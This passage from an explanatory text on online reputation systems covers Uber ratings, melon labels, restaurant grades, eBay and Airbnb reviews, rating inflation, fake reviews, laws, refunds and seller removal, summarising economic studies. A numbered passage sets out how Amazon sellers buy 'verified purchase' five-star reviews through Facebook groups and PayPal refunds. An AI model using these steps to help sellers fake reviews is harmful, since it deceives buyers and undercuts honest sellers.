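- **Tracking.** Passengers could follow the route on a phone and compare it with the one the navigation system suggested.
- **Ratings.** Passengers rated 73.5 per cent of trips, and Uber considered removing drivers whose average fell below 4.5 stars.
- **Complaints.** Uber adjusted the fare on one trip in 170, most often because of an inefficient route. Passengers complained to the authorities about only one taxi trip in 6,356.
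- **Pay.** At 30 miles an hour, an extra mile earned a taxi driver $2.50. Uber charged $2.45 for that mile, and its driver kept between $1.72 and $1.96 after commission.

Each of these could have reduced detours on its own. A refund takes away the gain from a detour even if nobody sees a rating, and lower pay per mile makes a detour less tempting. Tracking raises the chance that a passenger notices. Liu and colleagues show that the package changed drivers' behaviour, but not how much of the change came from ratings.

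Uber's ratings also work differently from eBay's. Uber assigns drivers mainly by how close they are, so a driver with 4.9 stars does not attract more passengers than one with 4.7. Drivers instead risk being removed by the company, as about 3 per cent were. Uber is therefore more like a voter who can dismiss a politician than like buyers who take their business elsewhere.

Visibility also had a drawback. When an Uber driver took a shorter route than the matched taxi, passengers were less likely to give a high rating the more distance the driver saved. They probably couldn't tell a clever shortcut from an attempt to raise the fare. Like the mechanic who stops replacing engines, a driver could protect the record by doing what looked right, in this case following the navigation system. On short trips in the busiest part of Manhattan, taxis drove 1.5 per cent less distance than Uber cars.

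### Labelled melons and graded kitchens

In *Melons as Lemons*, Bai (2025) studied a watermelon market in a large Chinese city where sellers had no reputation for quality. Sellers knew more than buyers about which melons were sweet, but they did not sort them by sweetness or charge more for the better ones. A buyer who enjoyed a melon could not easily tell next time which others would be as good.

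In an experiment in 60 markets, Bai introduced labels that sellers could use to mark better melons. According to Microsoft's *Melons as Lemons* (2015), a summary of the project, 40 of the markets received one of two labels at random, either a sticker of a kind already common and often counterfeited or a new laser-cut label.

Sellers who put effort into quality gained little from the stickers, because buyers were slow to think better of melons that carried one (Bai 2021, working paper). Buyers learned about quality faster from the laser label, and sellers' profits rose, but not by enough for a small seller to cover the fixed cost of the equipment. When the experiment ended, all the markets went back to how they had been.

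That return is evidence that the sellers had been responding to what buyers could see, because the sellers had not changed. It also shows that a visible record can work as intended and still fail because of its cost. A single stall, unlike a large chain, could not spread the cost of a laser over many melons.

Governments sometimes pay for the checking instead. In the late 1990s, restaurants in Los Angeles had to start displaying cards with their hygiene grades. As Cabral and Hortaçsu report, Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie found in 2003 that hospital admissions fell after the cards appeared, and credited the fall to greater effort by restaurants. Jin and Leslie also found stronger reasons to keep clean among chain restaurants and those with many regular customers, which have more future business to lose.

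For years this was among the best-known evidence that a public grade changes behaviour. In 2019 Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader re-examined it with more data and could not confirm that the grades had reduced illness. A large salmonella outbreak had struck southern California before the grades were introduced, and as it subsided, illness fell in the same way in other counties in the region that had not changed their grading. Restaurants may still have cleaned their kitchens because of the cards, but we can't tell that from the hospital figures.

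## What makes real ratings a weak deterrent?

On a real site, unlike in the laboratory market, the record depends on buyers, who gain little by keeping it accurate. The faults of real ratings make the condition for care harder to meet, either by lowering q (the chance that skimping shows in the record) or by reducing how much of V (the value of later business) the seller loses when it does.

### Buyers who say nothing

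*The Limits of Reputation in Platform Markets* (Nosko and Tadelis, 2015) reports that about 65 per cent of eBay buyers leave a rating. In its data, the median seller had 100 per cent positive ratings, and a seller with 98 per cent was in the bottom tenth. Scores this high could mean that bad sellers leave eBay quickly or that unhappy buyers keep quiet.

Many dissatisfied buyers do seem to keep quiet. In October 2011, eBay's American site handled more than 44 million sales. Buyers left a negative rating on 0.39 per cent of them but opened a formal dispute over more than 1 per cent, although a dispute takes much more effort. Even if every negative rating came from a buyer who also opened a dispute, fewer than four in ten disputed sales received a negative rating. That is less than the 44 per cent needed to keep the parcel seller careful in the earlier example, though the comparison is rough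 because sellers are not to blame for every dispute.

Nosko and Tadelis judged sellers partly by how many buyers left no rating. Suppose two sellers each have 99 positive ratings and one negative, but the first has made 120 sales and the second 150. Both have a published score of 99 per cent. Dividing positive ratings by all sales gives the first 82.5 per cent and the second 66 per cent. Buyers couldn't work this out, because eBay did not publish the number of sales. Sellers with higher hidden scores gave buyers fewer bad experiences, so silence reveals something about a seller. In Dellarocas's model, where counting silence as positive worked best, buyers already knew what the seller was like and had nothing to learn from silence.

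### Harm that falls on other sellers

An unhappy buyer who says nothing may also stop using the site. Nosko and Tadelis followed 935,326 people who joined eBay in 2011 and found that 38 per cent of them bought only once. Many probably wanted a single item, but seller quality mattered too. Buying from a seller in the top quarter of hidden scores rather than the bottom quarter made a buyer about 4 percentage points more likely to use eBay again within 180 days, and about 2 points more likely to return to the same seller.

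Most of the business that a bad seller drives away would have gone to other sellers. Of the 38,149 buyers who made between 20 and 29 purchases, only 116 bought everything from one seller. If a cheated buyer leaves the site and would otherwise have made 20 more purchases, one of them from the cheat, the cheat loses one sale and the other sellers lose 19. The V in the condition for care includes only the seller's own business, so a seller can find skimping profitable even when the site loses far more than the seller saves.

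New buyers react most strongly to a seller's quality. Its estimated effect on whether the buyer returned to eBay was about 16 times larger for a buyer's third purchase than for purchases after the thousandth. Nosko and Tadelis suggest that buyers learn about eBay from each sale, so one bad purchase changes a newcomer's opinion of the site much more than a regular's.

### Moving better sellers up the page

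eBay tested whether it could use the hidden scores to reduce this harm. From 14 December 2011 to 2 January 2012, it moved sellers with higher scores up the search results on a tenth of its American traffic. The researchers compared 1.26 million people who saw the new order with 11.5 million who saw the usual one.

| | Usual order | New order |
|---|---|---|
| Average hidden score of the sellers people bought from | 61.57% | 62.27% |
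| People who bought on eBay again within 180 days | 61.55% | 61.85% |

People who saw the new order were just as likely to buy something during the experiment, so the change did not seem to hide what they were looking for. The gain in returning buyers shrank from 0.3 to about 0.1 percentage points when the researchers allowed for small differences in how much the two groups had bought before. But the sellers' average score had risen by only 0.7 points, and if the effect grew in proportion, sellers who scored 10 points higher would bring back between one and two more buyers in every 100. The gain was clear among people with four or fewer past purchases, and too small to detect among those with 60 or more.

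This improvement came from selection. Sellers did not know about the new order, so it gave them no reason to take more care. They would have a reason if they knew that missing ratings could move them down the page, because a disappointed buyer who wrote nothing would still count against them. But Nosko and Tadelis advise sites not to publish a score that counts missing ratings, because sellers would then harass buyers who had not left a rating.

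### Paying for the missing reviews

*Tit for Tat?* (Holtz and Fradkin, 2020) describes an Airbnb experiment on guests who had still not written a review many days after their stay. The company offered half of them a $25 coupon for writing one. The coupon raised the review rate by 70 per cent and lowered the share of five-star reviews by 8 percentage points, so guests who usually didn't write reviews were less satisfied than those who did.

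The extra reviews did not help later guests choose. Fradkin reports in *Do Incentives to Review Help the Market?* that, over periods of up to a year, homes whose guests had received the offer did not sell more nights, and later guests seemed slightly less well matched to them. The paid reviews were more critical than voluntary ones but tracked the quality of the homes less closely. More ratings therefore do not necessarily raise q, because skimping must also make a bad rating more likely. A reviewer who writes for a coupon may not take much care to distinguish good work from skimping.

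### Fear of the reply

Buyers may also keep quiet because they fear retaliation from the seller. eBay stopped sellers from giving buyers bad ratings in 2008, but Nosko and Tadelis mention one seller who later threatened a buyer by phone over a negative rating and another who sued for defamation.

Airbnb lets hosts and guests rate each other. In an experiment in May and June 2014, it hid some hosts' and guests' reviews until both sides had written one or a deadline had passed, while others could see each other's reviews immediately, as before. Hiding the reviews prevented hosts from answering a bad review with another, and guests from earning a kind review by writing one first.

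The change made reviews a little more critical. Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz (2021) report in *Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-sided Reputation Systems* that the share of guests' reviews with five stars fell from 74 to 73 per cent, and the share with negative text rose from 13 to 14 per cent. Guests' one-star reviews fell by 31 per cent, because some had been revenge for a host's criticism. Hiding reviews therefore raises q and spares careful hosts some of the undeserved bad ratings through which a noisy record harms honest sellers.

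People also wrote more reviews, partly because they wanted to see what the other side had said. Once the other side had written a review, guests were 39 per cent more likely to write theirs within a day, and hosts were 74 per cent more likely.

These effects are small, even though the rule removed most of the opportunity for retaliation. Ratings changed in much the same way after Airbnb extended the rule to everyone in July 2014, so people's initial unfamiliarity with it probably doesn't explain the small effects. Fear of retaliation therefore explains little of why Airbnb's ratings are so high. Fradkin and colleagues also found that the more honest reviews did not reduce adverse selection, and that guests in the experiment did not book more trips afterwards.

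### Ratings that rise by themselves

Even buyers who have nothing to fear may give a good rating out of kindness. In *Reputation Inflation*, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2020) studied a website where employers hire freelancers for remote work such as programming and data entry. At the start of 2007 the average rating was 3.74 stars out of 5. By May 2016 it was 4.85, and the share of jobs with a perfect rating had risen from 33 to 85 per cent. They found a similar rise in four other marketplaces, including one for home rentals.

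By one estimate, about two-thirds of the increase in ratings was inflation, meaning that employers gave more stars for the same satisfaction. To separate inflation from real improvement in the freelancers' work, the researchers trained a computer model on early reviews to predict the stars from employers' written comments, then applied it to later reviews. Based on the comments, the average should have risen from 3.96 to 4.25 between 2006 and 2016, but it rose to 4.86. Employers who called the work "terrible" gave it 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015. If employers had also become more generous with words, the true share of inflation would be larger.

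Employers were more frank in private. For a time the website also asked whether they would hire the same freelancer again, and promised not to show the answer to freelancers or other employers. About 15 per cent said "definitely not" or "probably not", while fewer than 4 per cent publicly gave three stars or less. Among those who said "definitely not", 28 per cent still publicly gave the freelancer more than four stars.

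In March 2015 the website began publishing averages of the private scores. It updated each freelancer's average only after five new scores, so freelancers usually couldn't tell who had given which. The private scores began to rise at once, although the written comments hardly changed. Freelancers could not easily retaliate against an employer they couldn't identify, so Filippas and colleagues conclude that many employers did not want to harm the freelancer's prospects.

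The more business a seller would lose from a bad rating, the less willing people are to leave one, which weakens ratings as a deterrent. A site that makes its ratings matter more may therefore end up with less informative ratings.

Inflation also makes a good rating worth less, as the researchers' model shows. Suppose half of all freelancers are good and succeed on 90 per cent of jobs, while the rest succeed on 50 per cent. A successful job is worth $1,000 to the employer, who sees only the freelancer's latest rating, good or bad, and pays what the job is worth on average.

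| Disappointed employers who leave a bad rating | Pay after a good rating | Pay after a bad rating | Average loss after a failed job |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | $757 | $567 | $190 |
| Half | $724 | $567 | $78 |

When half of disappointed employers give good ratings out of kindness, only half of failed jobs lead to a bad rating. A bad rating also does less harm, because good ratings are less impressive. Together, these effects cut the average loss from a failed job by almost 60 per cent.

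High ratings are still useful, since Hui and colleagues found that they soon distinguish good eBay sellers from bad ones. But buyers have to know the scale, and a newcomer may mistake 98 per cent for an excellent score. Holtz and Fradkin suggest that sites could show how a seller compares with others, or rely more on private feedback. The freelance website's experience suggests that private feedback works only while it stays private.

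Sellers can also raise their ratings by cutting prices, because buyers judge a purchase partly by what they paid. *Harvesting Ratings* reviews evidence for this and models firms that set prices with their future ratings in mind. A seller who puts in slightly less effort and charges slightly less may keep a good rating, which makes the rating a poorer guide to the seller's effort.

### Forged reviews of hotels

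Fake reviews are hard to measure because good ones look real. Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier (2014), in *Promotional Reviews*, avoided having to identify fakes by comparing two travel websites. Anyone could review a hotel on TripAdvisor, but Expedia accepted reviews only from people who had booked a night at the hotel through its site in the previous six months. Faking a review was therefore much easier on TripAdvisor.

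The researchers expected independent hotels with small owners to fake the most reviews. A company that owns many hotels puts all of them at risk if it is caught faking reviews for one, and a well-known chain gains less from good reviews. If the only difference were that TripAdvisor's users were harder or easier to please than Expedia's, the gap between the two sites' ratings would be about the same for all kinds of hotel.

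Researchers estimate that an independent hotel with a small owner had seven more fake positive reviews on TripAdvisor than a chain hotel with a large owner. The average hotel had 120 reviews, 37 of them with five stars. Hotels also seemed to post fake negative reviews of their neighbours. A hotel next door to an independent one with a small owner had about six more of these than a hotel with no neighbour nearby, while the average hotel had 30 reviews with one or two stars. These figures are differences between kinds of hotel, so they don't show how many fakes there were in total. The estimates also depend on the assumption that users of the two sites compared liked chains equally.

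Fake praise weakens deterrence by hiding real complaints, so a hotel loses less business when it skimps. Fake complaints weaken it by making a careful hotel's business less valuable, which gives the hotel less reason to protect that business. Bad luck in the post has the same effect on a careful parcel seller.

### Bought reviews on Amazon

Requiring a purchase makes fake reviews more expensive but does not prevent them. He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2021), in *The Market for Fake Reviews*, sent research assistants into private Facebook groups where Amazon sellers recruit reviewers. On an average day in 2020 they found about 23 groups, with about 16,000 members each. Sellers posted an average of 568 requests a day in each group.

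The trade works as follows:

1. The seller shows a picture of the product and tells the reviewer which words to search for on Amazon, because a direct link might give the scheme away.
2. The reviewer buys the product at the normal price, so Amazon marks the review as a "verified purchase".
3. The reviewer waits about ten days, then posts five stars, ideally with a detailed comment and photographs.
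4. The seller refunds the price through PayPal. About 15 per cent of products also came with a commission, which averaged $6.24.

Over nine months the researchers identified about 1,500 products whose sellers were buying reviews. In the weeks after a seller began buying, the number of new reviews roughly doubled and the average rating rose. The rating fell back within two to four weeks, but sales stayed higher for longer. To check that the fake reviews had caused the extra sales, the researchers looked at a short period when Amazon deleted reviews in bulk. Sellers who bought reviews just before the deletions did not get the usual boost in ratings, and their products sold less well than those of other sellers who bought reviews.

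Sherry He and colleagues conclude that mostly low-quality products use fake reviews, and that buyers are misled. They found that after sellers stopped buying reviews, ratings and sales fell and the share of one-star reviews rose substantially, especially for new products. Some theorists have argued that fake reviews could be harmless or even useful, because the seller of a good new product might buy a few to get started, knowing that satisfied customers would soon supply real ones. Dellarocas showed in 2006 that the best sellers might even buy the most. If good products were the main users of fake reviews, ratings should have stayed high after the buying stopped.

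Fake reviews limit how much a bad review can cost a seller. On a product with an average of 4.3 stars, about five extra five-star reviews cancel out a single one-star review. If the item costs the seller $8 to supply and the reviewer wants a $6 commission, each fake costs $14 before Amazon's fees, so cancelling out the bad review costs $70. Suppose skimping saves $8 and a bad review would otherwise cost a busy seller $1,000 in later sales. A 1 per cent chance of a bad review is enough to deter skimping if the seller can't buy fakes, but the chance has to be more than 11 per cent if they can.

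Amazon deleted about half of the reviews on these products, but it took more than 100 days on average, and by then the sellers had already made the extra sales. As with the delayed complaints in Shapiro's model, a penalty that arrives months later deters much less than an immediate one.

Fake reviews may be detectable sooner. A researcher who collected similar data explained in Nautilus, a science magazine, that sellers who buy reviews have to buy them from a fairly small number of people. Products with many reviewers in common therefore stand out in a map of who reviewed what, even if each review looks real.

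### Laws against fake reviews

A US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) rule bans six practices and allows penalties of up to $53,088 per violation, according to Everything-PR's *FTC Fake Review Rule* (2026). A one in 1,000 chance of the full penalty costs a seller $53 on average, nearly four times the $14 that the fake review costs. The rule could deter sellers even if the FTC catches very few of them, as long as it can reach them and collect the money.

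The commission also pursues fake reviews as part of larger cases. In October 2026 a federal court halted the business of Digital Forensics Corporation, which sells help to victims of sexual blackmail, after the FTC accused the company of false promises and deceptive reviews.

Britain banned fake reviews in April 2025 and gave its Competition and Markets Authority the power to fine companies up to 10 per cent of their worldwide turnover. European Union rules in force since May 2022 forbid traders to post or commission false reviews, and require those who publish reviews to explain whether and how they check that the reviewers bought the product.

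Even so, the trade in fake reviews continues. *Five Stars Only* (Osborne, 2026), a report for the advocacy group Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project, describes sellers who still recruit reviewers on Facebook, and specialised websites that organise people or automated accounts to post on Amazon and Google Maps. Many of those involved are outside Canada, where its regulators can't easily reach them, and brokers have adapted to each improvement in detection. Honest sellers who see rivals buy reviews and go unpunished are tempted to buy some too.

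For this reason, Osborne wants governments to put more of the responsibility on the websites. Fake reviews can increase the sales that websites earn money from, but buyers who feel cheated may leave. Canada's Competition Bureau is investigating whether Amazon has a "business interest" in leaving fake reviews up, but has made no finding against the company.

A George Mason University study suggests that businesses can lose customers' trust by using fake positive reviews, according to Scripps News' *Why fake positive reviews may hurt businesses more than help* (2026). This risk can deter only sellers who have a reputation to protect and whom buyers might catch. The Amazon sellers in the Facebook groups were almost never well-known brands.

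### Refunds

Many websites no longer rely on ratings alone and now promise buyers their money back if an item doesn't arrive or doesn't match its description. If the seller has to pay the refund, it takes away the profit from skimping, whatever later buyers do.

The parcel seller keeps 10 by skimping and 2 by taking care. If cheated buyers get the 10 back from the seller at least 80 per cent of the time, taking care is at least as profitable as skimping, even on a single sale. The refund and the record can also work together. Suppose skimping shows in the record only a quarter of the time. At a δ of 0.9, the threat of lost business is worth 4.5, less than the 8 the seller saves by skimping. But if cheated buyers also get a refund at least 35 per cent of the time, the two together are enough to deter skimping.

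When the website pays for a refund itself, the buyer is protected but the seller keeps the money. Buyers who are sure of a refund also have less reason to check a seller's ratings, so a bad record loses the seller fewer sales. Such a guarantee therefore weakens deterrence unless the website penalises the seller in some other way.

Refund requests also give the website information about sellers. A buyer who won't bother to leave a bad rating, or feels unkind leaving one, may still ask for the money back, which is why eBay had more disputes than negative ratings. Dishonest buyers can ask for refunds too, and careful sellers then lose money on parcels that arrived safely.

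### Removal

A website can also expel a seller. A ruined record would have cost eBay's postcard dealer only the $1.20 premium on each later lot, but expulsion would have cost him the whole $7 margin. At a δ of 0.95, a 6 per cent chance of expulsion would be enough to deter him, compared with a 35 per cent chance of a ruined record.

Expulsion works like the grim trigger in the theory, but the website carries it out, so buyers need not read ratings. It works only if the seller can't come back under a new name. Nosko and Tadelis contrast eBay, which for years left buyers to manage their own risks, with Amazon, which made it harder to join, held back sellers' money and removed bad sellers quickly. The website still needs a record to decide whom to remove, but that record can include disputes and private messages that buyers never see. Mistakes matter more with expulsion, because a careful seller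 with a run of bad luck could lose the whole business.

### Badges and hidden sellers

A badge summarises a seller's record so that a buyer can take it in at a glance. eBay marks sellers who meet its standards for the badge as "Top Rated". In Nosko and Tadelis's data, buyers had fewer bad experiences with these sellers than with those below eBay's standards, even after the researchers controlled for ratings and the hidden score. The badge therefore carried information that the other scores lacked.

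A website that awards badges to sellers, like the ratings agency in Ekmekci's model, uses all the information it has but publishes very little of it. Sellers who might gain or lose the badge have a strong reason to take care. Those far below the standard have little reason to improve slightly, and those far above it can let their service slip without losing the badge.

On StubHub, a ticket resale site that eBay owned at the time, buyers did not know who was selling to them, and StubHub settled every dispute itself. Nosko and Tadelis point out that this makes seller ratings unnecessary. It also ends the spillover between sellers, because a buyer who receives a bad ticket blames StubHub. StubHub then loses all of that buyer's later business, so it has a reason to police its sellers.
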